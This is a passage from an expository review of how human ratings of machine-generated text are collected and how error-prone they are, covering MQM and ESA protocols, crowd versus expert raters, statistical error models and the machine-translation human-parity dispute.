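# Annotation error in human evaluation of generated text: can expert ratings be treated as error-free?

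## How people rate generated text, and what counts as an error in a rating

In text generation, a computer program produces written language. *Text Generation* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026), a review of 257 papers, divides the field into five main tasks: open-ended writing, summarisation, translation, paraphrasing and question answering. Most of these tasks have no single right output. A sentence has many acceptable translations and an article has many acceptable summaries, so researchers cannot mark a system against an answer key. They therefore ask people to read its output and rate it.

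Researchers have studied human ratings of generated text most closely in machine translation. The yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has organised human ratings of competing systems since 2006, and much evaluation research has adopted its practices.

### Three ways to rate one sentence

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) includes a gardening sentence that a system translated from English into German. The English "All collards, kale, chard is transplanted." became "Alle Kohlköpfe, Grünkohl, Schmalz sind verpflanzt". The system translated "kale" correctly, but it rendered "collards" as *Kohlköpfe* (cabbages) and "chard" as *Schmalz* (lard).

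The simplest way to rate this output is to give it a number on a scale. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) used a scale from 0 to 6, where 6 means perfect meaning and grammar, 4 means most of the meaning with few grammar mistakes, 2 means some of the meaning with significant parts missing, and 0 means nonsense. Two of the three vegetables are wrong, so a 2 seems fair, though a rater who considers cabbages close enough to collards might give a 3. WMT has long used a finer scale, from 0 to 100, called Direct Assessment. A single number is quick to collect, but it doesn't show where the errors are.

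Raters can also choose between two outputs. Imagine a second system that wrote *Mangold*, the German word for chard, and kept the cabbages. The method is attractive because nearly every rater would prefer this version, including those who would disagree over whether it deserves a 3 or a 4. But a choice doesn't show how much better the preferred output is, and that output may still be a poor translation. Van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019), in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, counted the methods in papers from two 2018 conferences and found five-point scales 14 times and preferences 10 times. By 2026 the balance had shifted towards comparison, which Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, describe as the dominant approach outside translation. They give the example of Chatbot Arena, where members of the public choose between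 two models.

The most laborious method is to mark the errors themselves. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is the best-known protocol of this kind. The rater highlights each faulty stretch of text and gives it a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and a severity. In the version that Freitag and colleagues drew up, a major error may confuse or mislead the reader. A minor error is one that a reader would notice without being misled. There is also a neutral mark for things that reflect the reviewer's preferred style and do not count as errors. In the usual weighting the score of a segment (the piece of text under rating, a sentence or a paragraph) is

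$$\text{MQM score} = 5 \times (\text{major errors}) + 1 \times (\text{minor errors}).$$

Translating chard as lard would mislead a gardener, so it is a major mistranslation and adds 5 points. If the rater treats the cabbage error as minor, it adds 1 point, and the sentence scores 6. The version with *Mangold* scores 1. Zero is a perfect score and higher scores are worse, though some researchers flip the sign and would write 6 as −6.

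Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for major errors on practical grounds. They tried weights from 1 to 10 and kept the one that best combined a stable ranking of systems with the ability to tell them apart. They did not measure how much more a major error harms a reader than a minor one. Their scheme makes exceptions for minor punctuation errors, which add only 0.1, and for segments too garbled for anyone to list their errors, which score 25. Raters mark at most five errors per segment, so 25 is also the worst possible score. Kocmi and colleagues point out that the score also grows with segment length. If the lard sentence appeared twice in one segment, the segment would score 12, although the translation would be no worse.

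Their own protocol, Error Span Annotation (ESA), is a compromise. Raters mark error spans as major or minor without categorizing them, then score the segment from 0 to 100 with their marks still in view. That score determines how systems rank, and the marking is mainly there to make raters look closely before scoring. The lard sentence got 17. In the contrastive version by Zouhar and colleagues, raters see several translations side by side but still score each one from 0 to 100, with a written description for each band of scores. By those descriptions, a 17 means the translation is unusable without complete retranslation, which is harsh for two wrong nouns.

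MQM and ESA are now the de facto gold standards at WMT, according to *Beyond Prompts* (2026). WMT first used scores for adequacy and fluency, switched to rankings in 2008, and replaced rankings with Direct Assessment in 2017. In 2025 it used ESA for most language pairs and MQM for two, and for 2026 it chose contrastive ESA with three outputs on the screen.

### Who does the rating

Raters fall into roughly three groups. Crowd workers take small paid tasks on online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and researchers often know little about their skills. Trained evaluators have the necessary languages and have practised the protocol, but need not have worked in the field. Domain professionals work in a relevant field, such as translators who rate translations or English teachers who rate stories. In research papers, "expert" can mean either of the last two groups. Popov, Negodin and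 colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, complain that benchmark organisers often say "experts" but give few details of their qualifications or training.

The choice of raters can change the result a great deal. For Chinese-to-English translation in 2020, WMT's crowd workers ranked a human translation last of nine entries, but when Freitag and colleagues had professional translators rate the same material with MQM, it ranked above every machine translation. This difference may not be due to the raters alone, because the crowd workers checked outputs against an English reference translation and never used the Chinese source. The English–German half of the study is a fairer test, since crowd workers and professionals used the same scale from 0 to 6. The crowd's scores for the ten entries ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' scores ranged from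 3.32 to 5.16. One entry was a human translation that linguists had deliberately paraphrased as freely as they could. The crowd ranked it fifth, among the machine translations, while the professionals ranked it third, behind only the other two human translations. Freitag and colleagues interpret this as a crowd preference for literal translations that are easy to check.

Raters whom a paper might call experts also differ from one another. Popov and colleagues gave English–Russian translations to in-house evaluators, native Russian speakers with advanced English, who used nearly the same ESA set-up as WMT. These evaluators marked 3.34 errors per segment and took a median of about two and a half minutes, while WMT's raters marked 0.65 and took roughly half a minute. Thirteen professional translators, working with a more detailed protocol, marked 4.66 and took over six minutes. A higher count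 does not necessarily mean more correct marks, and the more detailed protocol may explain some of the gap between the professionals and the evaluators. But the protocol is unlikely to explain the fivefold gap between the evaluators and WMT's raters, since both groups used nearly the same one.

A drawback of MQM is its cost. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that trained MQM experts are paid up to twice as much as translators or bilingual speakers, and that an MQM rating costs up to about ten times as much as a plain score.

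Experts may also not always be the right people to ask. Van der Lee and colleagues distinguish studies that use one to four expert judges from studies that use ten to sixty ordinary readers, and they cite evidence that expert judgements predict readers' reactions only to a limited extent. That probably matters for a bedtime story, though it may not matter much for a patent translation.

### From single ratings to a verdict on a system

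A rating of one segment is a segment-level score. To get a system-level score, researchers average each segment's ratings if it had more than one rater, then average over all segments. In the English–German data of Freitag and colleagues, the best machine system averaged 2.02 MQM points and the best human translation 0.75, so the machine system's average penalty per segment was equivalent to about two minor errors. Freitag and colleagues had three raters for each segment. *REBEAL* (2026) lists three raters per segment for English–Chinese in WMT's 2022 MQM data, but only one for English–German and English–Russian.

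Where raters choose between outputs, the usual summary is the win rate, the share of inputs on which they prefer one system. The win rate can contradict the average score. Suppose system A gets 0, 0, 0 and 10 MQM error points on four sentences, and system B gets 1 on each. B has the better average, 1 against 2.5, but A is better on three of the four sentences, so raters who compared the pairs would give it a win rate of 75%. Both figures are correct, and which matters more depends on how the translations will be used. A company that translates medicine labels would care about the sentence with 10 points, though one that translates film dialogue might not.

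### Rating error

A rating error is the difference between the rating a person gave and the rating that correctly applying the instructions would give. In symbols, $r = t + e$, where $r$ is the recorded rating, $t$ the correct rating and $e$ the error. If the correct MQM score of the lard sentence is 6 and a rater overlooks *Schmalz* and gives it 1, the error is −5.

Errors like that one are random if they occur as often in ratings of one system's output as in ratings of another's, as when a rater occasionally skips a word regardless of the system. Averaging reduces these errors, and if the ratings are independent, the typical error of the average falls with the square root of the number of ratings. For example, if single ratings are typically off by 3 points, the average of nine is typically off by about 1.

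Systematic error leans the same way each time. Picture a rater who takes any free rendering for a mistranslation. Each time a system translates freely and well, this rater adds a major error that is not there, and the segment looks 5 points worse than it is. Ten thousand more segments from the same rater will not help. Nor will more raters, if they share the habit. The average settles down nicely, on the wrong number. (Whether the order of two systems changes as a result depends on whether both translate freely.)

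The word "correct" is a weakness in the definition because it implies that the instructions, applied properly, lead to one rating, and sometimes they do not.

### Why two raters differ

Suppose one rater gives the lard sentence 6 points and another gives it a different score. The difference has at least four possible explanations, only some of which involve a rating error.

The colleague may have missed something, which is the kind of slip described earlier. Such slips certainly happen. As an attention check, Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words, producing lines such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." MQM-trained raters marked the random words 76% of the time.

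The colleague may instead have seen both wrong vegetables and judged them more harshly, marking two major errors for a score of 10. Some raters are consistently stricter than others. Freitag and colleagues gave six professionals equal workloads, with the same number of segments from each system. For English–German, the mildest rater averaged 1.69 points per segment and the strictest 2.45. For Chinese–English, the averages ranged from 3.50 to 6.27. The raters had different, partly overlapping documents, so some of the gap may come from harder texts. A strict rater's error is systematic for that rater, but averaging over a large pool of strict and mild raters can remove much of it.

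The instructions may also be unclear. In another of the ESA examples, "I've entered the burrata dimension," the system picked the German verb for entering data. The mistake affects two separate words, the auxiliary and the participle, and the rater marked both. If the mistake is major, marking both words adds up to 10 points under MQM weights, while marking the mistake once gives 5. Freitag and colleagues note that a translator might leave one inch in inches or convert it to 2.54 cm; they relied on the raters' judgement instead of writing a rule for every such case. Instructions for rating other kinds of text can be far vaguer. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, cite an analysis of 478 questions that researchers had asked raters, more than half of which came without a definition of the quality being rated. When the rules allow two readings, raters who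 follow different ones have not made an error in the sense defined above.

Finally, the two may have different tastes, so that one finds a sentence stiff and the other finds it dignified. MQM has a neutral mark for such opinions, which carries no penalty, but the line between a neutral remark and a minor style error is also partly a matter of taste. Summaries leave even more room for differences in taste. In one study that Gehrmann and colleagues describe, people chose the sentences of a document that belonged in its summary, and a majority agreed on only 0.6 sentences per document on average.

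All four reasons look alike in the data. A five-point gap between two raters could mean that one wasn't paying attention or that both ratings are defensible, and an agreement coefficient (a measure of how closely raters match) doesn't separate the four reasons.

### What the ratings decide

Human ratings can determine which system is ranked best. In 2025, WMT's organisers announced in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the human ranking would override the automatic one because it was more reliable. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human raters then found it considerably weaker than the best systems, as Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*.

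The same ratings are also used to judge automatic metrics, which are programs that score text. For its 2026 task, WMT (2026) planned to rank metrics by how well their scores correlate with human scores, which it called "gold-standard scores". This method penalizes a metric for being right where the rater was wrong. When Freitag and colleagues replaced WMT's older ratings with MQM ratings by professionals, the ranking of the metrics changed completely. Developers also train new metrics on human ratings, so a bias shared by raters can carry over into the metrics that replace them.

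Views differ on how far the ratings can be trusted. One view is that careful expert ratings are close enough to the truth to be treated as those of an oracle, an imagined rater who is always right. Another is that expert ratings are measurements like any other, and nobody should rely on them without an estimate of their error. A third is that much of the disagreement between raters is legitimate, so that many texts have no single correct rating.

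## The view that expert ratings can stand in for the truth

Measuring how often an automatic metric is wrong requires correct answers to compare it with. In *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation*, Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues (2023) used human ratings as the correct answers. In their limitations section, they call it a "strong assumption" that human ratings are equivalent to those of an oracle. But they argue that the ratings in two of their three datasets "can be seen as close to oracle ratings" because experts supplied them. These datasets were SummEval, which contains rated news summaries, and the English–German news translations from WMT21. For the third dataset, a set of chatbot replies, they had only crowd workers. They collected three judgements for each pair of replies and used a program called MACE to give more weight to workers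 who seemed trustworthy.

### What follows if the experts are right

Deriu and colleagues define the oracle as that which determines, given an input and two outputs, which output is better or that neither is. An automatic metric makes the same comparison but is sometimes wrong.

They first looked at what happens when researchers ignore those mistakes. For each input, the output with the higher metric score wins, and a system counts as better if it wins significantly more often. Averaged over several metrics, the results matched those from human ratings for 47% of chatbot pairs, 55% of summarisation system pairs (judged on relevance) and 52% of translation system pairs. In most of the mismatches, one system was significantly better according to the metric, but the human ratings showed no significant difference. In 7% to 19% of all pairs, the system that was better according to the metric was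 worse according to the human ratings.

The systems and metrics date from 2022 or earlier, so these percentages don't describe current ones. A mismatch also doesn't necessarily mean that the metric is wrong. The researchers had human ratings for only 100 summaries per system but metric scores for 11,000, and a larger sample can reveal a real difference that a smaller one misses.

The researchers correct the metric using a small batch of outputs rated by people. They count how often, and in which direction, the metric departs from those ratings. They use the counts to adjust the metric's win rate, and collect further batches until one system is clearly ahead or the budget runs out. The corrected verdicts matched those of a full human evaluation for around 90% of the chatbot and summary pairs and 65% of the translation pairs, and none reversed the winner. (The paper's abstract gives a higher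 figure, 95%.) The procedure used between a third and about half of the human ratings needed for a full evaluation. The metrics contributed little to this saving, since the same procedure needed between 34% and 59% of the ratings without any metric.

When researchers treat expert ratings as the truth, any error in the ratings passes into their results. Suppose a metric identifies the better of two translations 80% of the time and a human rater does so 90% of the time, with no ties and independent mistakes. The two agree when both are right (72%) or both are wrong (2%). A researcher who treats the rater's choices as correct will conclude that the metric is right 74% of the time, because some of the rater's mistakes are counted as the metric's. Human error can also make a metric look better than it is. If the rater's mistakes all fall on translations that the metric also gets wrong, perhaps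 fluent ones with the wrong meaning, the two agree 90% of the time, although the metric is still right only 80% of the time.

The correction cannot remove the rater's errors, because it adjusts the metric towards the rater's judgments. If system A produces the better translation for 60% of inputs, a rater who is right 90% of the time will report about 58%, and the corrected metric will also settle at about 58%.

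*On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems*, an earlier paper from the same group (von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues, 2022), goes further and calls expert MQM ratings "error-free". It counts a translation as adequate only if no rater marked any error in it. With 527 translations per system, 67% of Facebook's WMT21 translations and 58% of Huawei's were adequate, which gave a 99.8% probability that Facebook's system was better. That figure accounts for the limited number of translations but not for mistakes by the raters, because the paper assumes they made none. The all-or-nothing rule also makes the result more sensitive to such mistakes, since one wrongly marked comma error is enough to make a perfect translation count as inadequate.

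### Professionals and crowds on the same translations

The main argument for trusting experts is that system rankings change, seemingly for the better, when experts do the rating. Freitag and colleagues showed this most fully, using systems from WMT 2020. Their professional translators rated 1,418 English segments and 2,000 Chinese ones three times each, with the whole document in view. WMT's own evaluation had only 0.47 usable ratings per segment for English–German, from a mix of researchers and translators, and 0.86 for Chinese–English, from crowd workers.

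Under MQM, DiDi_NLP fell from second to seventh among the eight Chinese–English machine systems, and the freely paraphrased German translation rose from last place to third. The professionals also penalized machine translations more heavily than ordinary human translations, on average 2.9 times as much for English–German and 1.5 times as much for Chinese–English.

The best evidence for this view is that a separate group of professionals, whom Freitag and colleagues had asked for scores from 0 to 6, ranked the systems in almost the same order. For English–German, the two rankings of ten entries differ only in the order of two neighbouring systems. For Chinese–English, they differ only by a tie. Two groups who rated mostly at random would not have produced such similar rankings, though two groups with the same professional prejudices might have. The groups agreed much less on single segments,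 where the rank correlation was about 0.5 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). Expert ratings may therefore be a good substitute for the truth when comparing systems but a poor one when judging single sentences.

Freitag and colleagues give no chance-corrected agreement score, so it is less clear how closely individual raters agreed. They compare each rater's average penalty with the group's and judge the differences "not severe". But some differences within single categories were large. One Chinese–English rater gave 1.13 penalty points per segment for fluency errors, while another gave 0.33. One English–German rater hardly ever used the category for awkward style.

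Automatic metrics offer some outside support for the MQM scores. For English–German, the metrics' system scores had an average correlation of 0.88 with MQM and 0.54 with WMT. For Chinese–English, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.32, though with so few systems these could be due to chance. Almost every metric came closer to the MQM ranking than WMT's human raters did. These comparisons left out the human translations, which the metrics handled badly. Including them sharply reduced the metrics' agreement with MQM.

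Freitag and colleagues also asked how many ratings a reliable evaluation needs. Here they relied on the oracle assumption themselves, drawing smaller samples from their MQM data and treating the full data as the ground truth. Coming close to the full-data ranking took about 950 ratings per system for English–German and about 3,700 for Chinese–English. These figures are estimates of how many ratings it takes to approach the opinion of these six raters. If all six overlook the same kind of error, it will be missing from the full data too.

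### The dispute over human parity

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that a Microsoft system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. It defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's ratings of the machine and human translations. The raters were bilingual crowd workers, who scored translations of single sentences from 0 to 100. The best version of the system averaged 69.0 and the human translation 68.5, with at least 1,827 ratings for each.

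The study was careful by the standards of its time. Hassan and colleagues included damaged translations to catch inattentive workers, ran the evaluation three times on the same sentences and then ran it on three other samples. But nearly the same workers took part in all three runs on the same sentences, so repeating the evaluation could reveal chance variation but not a habit the workers shared. The definition of parity was also weak, because raters who notice less report smaller differences, which makes parity easier to reach.

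Two other groups then had professional translators judge the same material. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, compared two professionals with three bilingual researchers in language technology who had no translation qualifications. All five ranked the human translation, Microsoft's and Google's, and could see the surrounding sentences. On texts originally written in Chinese, the professionals put the human translation 1.05 points ahead of Microsoft's on a scale derived from the rankings, while the researchers put it 0.38 ahead, which was not significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more than the researchers did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.254 against 0.130. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, so 0.254 is still low. With only two professionals, the difference between the groups might partly reflect the individuals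 chosen.

One of their examples suggests professionals can be lenient too. The human translation of a line about a Los Angeles library began "Take a look of the astounding architecture", with the wrong preposition, while Microsoft's began "A sneak peek at the stunning architecture". Neither professional ranked the human version below Microsoft's. They may have missed the preposition or thought it unimportant, but a ranking doesn't show which.

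Toral and colleagues also found that the source text affected the ratings. About half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English, and such text tends to be simpler. On these sentences, the five raters together gave Microsoft's system a slightly higher score than the human translation, though the difference was not significant.

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) had professionals compare the human translation with Microsoft's, sometimes in isolated sentences and sometimes in whole articles. When the raters judged how well isolated sentences conveyed the Chinese, they preferred the machine translation 50% of the time and the human one 41% of the time, a difference that chance could explain. With whole articles, they preferred the machine translation 37% of the time and the human one 52% of the time, a statistically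 significant difference.

Professional experience alone did not overturn the parity finding on accuracy. Professionals who read isolated sentences found no significant difference, as the crowd workers had, and professionals found one only when they read whole articles. In one news story, Microsoft's system called the same event the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A reader who sees only the English version of the second sentence cannot know that the name is wrong.

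If the ratings of whole articles are right, the professionals' ratings of isolated sentences contained a systematic error in the machine's favour. Läubli and colleagues also suspect a bias among the raters who judged accuracy. Most were native Chinese speakers, who may have favoured the machine's more literal translations because these stayed close to their own language.

Researchers from the two groups later worked together on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). One of them, a native speaker of both languages, looked for errors in 150 sentences without knowing who or what had translated them, and found at least one error in 118 of the machine's sentences and 81 of the human translator's. The count supports the verdict on whole articles, although it rests on one person's judgement. It also shows errors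 in more than half of a professional's translated sentences, and experts presumably make mistakes when they rate translations too.

The joint paper recommends having professionals rate whole documents, using original source texts. WMT had already begun showing raters documents and using only original source texts in 2019. That year, raters judged a human English–Czech translation significantly better than a machine system that had beaten the human translation in 2018. The dispute shows why "expert rating" is an incomplete description unless we know what the experts could see. It doesn't show whether current systems match professional translators, because Microsoft's 2018 system translated each sentence on its own.

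### The experts behind SummEval

Much of the case for having experts rate summaries goes back to *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020). Three experts and a separate group of crowd workers rated news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The experts rated 100 summaries from each of 16 systems. Fabbri and colleagues averaged the scores within each group and found a correlation close to zero between experts and crowd workers, so at least one of the groups can't have been measuring quality very well.

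The usual conclusion is that the crowd was wrong. The experts rated in two rounds, and their agreement reached 0.71 after the second, though they still disagreed most about relevance and coherence. *HaRiM+* (2022), a paper on a metric for summaries, gives this improvement as a reason to trust the experts rather than the crowd, and notes that the experts received new instructions between the rounds.

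That is a weaker reason than it may seem, because new instructions can teach three people to apply the same arbitrary rule as well as to notice real flaws. Crowd workers can also reach high agreement if the task is precise enough. For *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), annotators checked one by one which facts a summary contained, and their agreement was about 0.75. The same paper reports agreement of 0.49 for SummEval's crowd workers. Broad questions, such as how relevant a summary is, may therefore explain part of the crowd's poor results.

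The preference for experts has nonetheless spread. For *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), a study of product-review summaries, researchers hired three master's students with experience in the field instead of crowd workers, citing SummEval as one reason. Whenever two students' ratings differed by 2 or more points on a five-point scale, the students discussed the summary and rated it again.

Deriu and colleagues built their oracle for summaries from the ratings of the three SummEval experts. They averaged the experts' scores for each summary and counted the summary with the higher average as better, however small the difference. If the experts gave one summary 4, 4 and 5 and another 4, 4 and 4, the first would count as better, although two of the three experts gave both the same score. That preference may be correct, but it could also result from one expert being too generous on a single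 rating.

### The best standard available

There are practical reasons to hold this view even if experts make mistakes. Researchers have to compare metrics and systems with something, and professionals have repeatedly noticed differences that crowds missed. MQM ratings also leave a record that others can check. For example, a reader can confirm in a German dictionary that *Schmalz* does not mean chard. Freitag and colleagues call such error marks a "platinum standard" because researchers can derive different scores from them, depending on which errors matter most for a given use. Deriu and colleagues hope to add the raters' uncertainty to their model, but warn that this is "not trivial". Until someone does it well, treating expert ratings as the truth at least gives researchers a common standard.

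Treating expert ratings as the truth is probably good enough for many decisions. In the 2020 English–German data, rating errors could put the best machine system above the best human translation only if they were large and mostly in the same direction. But the two best Chinese–English machine systems were just 0.10 points apart, which is a small margin to rely on when raters may have made mistakes. As systems improve, more of the comparisons that people care about are likely to be this close.

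The evidence that experts are better than crowds does not show how many errors experts make. An expert can be far more careful than a crowd worker and still miss many errors. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk tested their raters directly by including translations whose words had been shuffled into nonsense. One professional did so badly on these that the researchers discarded that person's ratings and hired a replacement. Subtler mistakes are harder to detect because someone has to check the experts' ratings. Although von Däniken and colleagues refer to error-free ratings, they acknowledge in their limitations that human ratings are not perfect. They write that MQM ratings might come close, but "there is no guarantee".

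## The view that expert ratings are measurements with error

Some researchers treat an expert's rating as a useful but slightly inaccurate measurement, and think anyone who relies on it should estimate the size of the error. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) provides direct evidence that even careful expert ratings contain error. When professional translators reviewed finished MQM ratings, either their own or a colleague's, the ratings improved.

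The usual model splits a rating into two parts. Imagine that everyone in a very large pool of raters scored the same translation. The average of all their scores is the translation's expected rating, and the gap between one person's score and that average is noise:

$$r = \mu(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here $r$ is the recorded rating, $x$ is the translation, $\mu(x)$ is its expected rating, and $\varepsilon$ is the noise, which averages to zero over the pool. If the pool would give the lard sentence 25 out of 100 on average and one rater gives it 17, the noise in that rating is −8.

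An expected rating isn't necessarily correct. If most of the pool misreads the instructions in the same way, the misreading becomes part of $\mu(x)$ and is not an error under the model.

### The perfect annotator

In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) worked out what the model implies for comparing systems. They used WMT's ratings from 2016 to 2019 of translations into English by 261 systems, scored from 0 to 100. The raters were crowd workers and researchers, not professional translators.

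Suppose a researcher picks one of a system's translations at random and asks one person to rate it. The result is hard to predict for two reasons: some of the translations are better than others, and people rate the same translation differently. The law of total variance says that the two contributions add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathrm{Var}(\mu(x)) + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(r \mid x)]$$

The first term on the right is the variance of quality across translations. The second is the variance among ratings of the same translation, averaged over all translations. For example, if a system's four translations have expected ratings of 90, 70, 50 and 30, the variance of quality is 500. If every rating is 10 points too high or too low, the second term is 100 and the total variance is 600.

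Wei and Jia then imagine a "perfect annotator", who always gives a translation exactly its expected rating. This removes only the second term, so the variance in the example falls only from 600 to 500. A perfect rating of one randomly chosen translation would still typically differ from the system's average of 60 by about 22 points, and only rating more translations can reduce this error.

Wei and Jia separated the two terms in real data using translations with more than one rating. In 2019 the total variance was 830, of which 459 was noise and 371 was variation in quality. The ratio of 830 to 371, about 2.2, is the number of ordinary ratings needed to match one perfect rating. In the other three years the ratio was between 1.5 and 2.5.

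They made the same calculation for the summaries in SummEval, which experts had also rated. Noise made up about 17% of the variance in the experts' ratings and about 41% in the crowd workers', so 1.2 expert ratings were equivalent to one perfect rating. The calculation measures only how far raters of the same kind differ from one another, so it gives less support for trusting experts than the figures might suggest. Since the experts and the crowd workers agreed so little about the systems, a perfect annotator modelled on one group would often contradict a perfect annotator modelled on the other.

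### When a metric beats several hundred ratings

Noise matters most when two systems are close in quality. With 600 ratings for each system and the 2019 variance, the estimated difference between two systems is typically off by about 1.7 points. If one system is really 1 point better, the worse system will score higher about 27% of the time.

A metric has the opposite weakness. It can easily score thousands of translations, so its estimate hardly changes from one sample of texts to the next, but the estimate may be biased. If the bias shrinks the real 1-point difference to half a point, the better system will still score higher almost every time. If the bias turns the difference into minus half a point, the worse system will score higher almost every time, and scoring more text won't help.

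In the WMT data, the metric BERTScore, which measures how closely a translation resembles a reference translation, picked the better system as reliably as 600 human ratings per system, or 300 error-free ones. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because they describe crowd ratings and systems from the 2010s. Even then, no metric that Wei and Jia tried came close to the experts on the summaries in SummEval, however few expert ratings they used.

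They also found that detecting a 1-point difference between two systems with about 90% accuracy took at least 10,000 perfect ratings, which at the 2019 ratio is equivalent to more than 22,000 ordinary ones. The number required is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so a 3-point difference needs only about a ninth as many. But in 2019 the top five Chinese–English systems at WMT were all within 3 points of one another.

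This calculation is probably too pessimistic for a well-planned evaluation, because it treats the ratings of the two systems as separate samples. When both systems translate the same sentences, a difficult sentence tends to lower both scores, so much of the variation in quality cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. If the perfect annotator rated an entire test set, we would know exactly which system did better on that set. The thousands of extra ratings are needed to draw a conclusion about texts that nobody has rated.

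Noise in human ratings also limits how accurate a metric can appear. Wei and Jia simulated repeated evaluations by drawing new samples from WMT's ratings. They estimated that an evaluator who always knew which system was better would still disagree with the human ratings on 4.7% of system pairs. BERTScore disagreed on 10.2%, mostly because of its own bias. They also cite a 2020 case in which WMT's human ratings contradicted most metrics on one pair of systems, but a second round of human ratings supported the metrics.

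### Whose average counts as the truth

Wei and Jia openly acknowledge that their entire analysis depends on the assumption that human ratings are unbiased, but this assumption is stronger than it may appear. They define a system's true quality as the average of infinitely many ratings from the kind of people who did the rating. By that definition, individual ratings can be noisy, but the raters cannot be wrong on average.

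Wei and Jia acknowledge that the annotator they assume to be perfect is a "noiseless crowdworker". If crowd workers favour literal translations, as Freitag and colleagues suspected, then this annotator always favours them. Wei and Jia point out that Freitag and colleagues made the same assumption about professionals. Crowd workers and professionals ranked the 2020 systems differently, so at least one of these assumptions must be false.

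A fuller model therefore needs a third term:

$$r = t + b(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here $t$ is the correct rating and $b(x)$ is the systematic error that the whole pool shares about translation $x$. The pool's ratings alone don't show how large $b(x)$ is. Its effect on a comparison depends on whether it is the same for both systems. The model also treats each rating as an independent draw from the pool, but a thousand ratings from a panel of six are not independent draws.

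### Expert raters ranked beside metrics

Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, compared one group of experts with others by evaluating human raters as if they were metrics. They treated one set of MQM ratings as the truth, as WMT does when it ranks metrics, and added other people's ratings of the same translations to the ranking. If the experts in the other groups are also close to the truth, they should rank near the top.

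No rater could belong to more than one group, because a shared rater would make the groups agree more than they should. Proietti and colleagues divided the six professionals from the 2020 English–German study into three groups and kept only the segments that had one rating from each group, which left 681 of the 1,418 segments. They prepared seven test sets from 2020 to 2024 this way, covering four translation directions.

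They used two measures of agreement. The system-level measure, soft pairwise accuracy, accounts for confidence as well as order. For each pair of systems, a statistical test produces one p-value from the ratings treated as truth and another from the ratings under examination. The credit is 1 minus the absolute difference between the two p-values, so p-values of 0.05 and 0.40 give a credit of 0.65. Raters who are unsure about a pair get full credit if the truth group was equally unsure.

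The segment-level measure takes two translations of the same source segment and checks whether both sets of ratings put them in the same order, or both have them tied. Many metrics almost never give two translations exactly the same score, so the measure treats small enough differences as ties.

The table shows the percentages for the six test sets that had more than one group of MQM raters. If a cell has several figures, each is for a different group.

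| Test set | Segments | Systems: other MQM raters | Systems: best metric | Single translations: other MQM raters | Single translations: best metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 English–German | 681 | 96.5, 90.4 | 86.8 | 58.9, 56.8 | 51.7 |
| 2020 Chinese–English | 895 | 88.1, 92.1 | 72.6 | 55.7, 52.8 | 50.7 |
| 2022 English–German | 583 | 94.5, 92.6 | 94.9 | 55.6, 61.1 | 59.3 |
| 2022 English–Chinese | 1,065 | 80.8, 87.2 | 87.7 | 47.1, 47.6 | 48.4 |
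| 2023 English–German | 145 | 93.2, 93.5, 88.9 | 94.5 | 57.7, 58.4, 46.7 | 62.5 |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 687 | 95.2, 95.5 | 93.2 | 52.9, 51.7 | 54.6 |

In 2020, both groups of experts beat every metric on both measures, but that lead mostly disappeared on the later test sets. For systems, the difference between the best metrics and the experts was usually not statistically significant. For single translations, the best metric beat every other expert group on three of the four later test sets, and one of the two groups on the fourth. The comparison slightly favors the metrics, because the table shows the best of several dozen metrics, while only two or three groups of people took part.

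Raters who used other protocols did worse. On the seventh test set, English–Spanish from 2024, raters using ESA reached 80.1% for systems and 63.8% for single translations, while the best metrics reached 86.1% and 69.2%.

### What it means to score below a metric

These results count against treating expert ratings as error-free. If each pair of translations has a correct order, two groups that order a pair differently cannot both be right. One group might be flawless, but both consisted of professionals who had followed the same kind of protocol, and the data give no reason to prefer either. In the 2022 English–German set, one expert group matched the official ratings on 61.1% of pairs and the other on 55.6%, so how skilled experts appear depends a good deal on which experts took part.

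It is much less clear that the metrics are better judges than the experts, because a metric that shares some of a group's mistakes can outrank better judges. Suppose two groups of experts each order 80 of 100 pairs correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 68 pairs. Now suppose a metric is wrong on 10 of the 20 pairs that the first group got wrong and on 15 of the other 80. It is right on only 75 pairs, fewer than either group. But it also agrees with the first group on 75 pairs, so it ranks above the second group when the first group's ratings are the standard.

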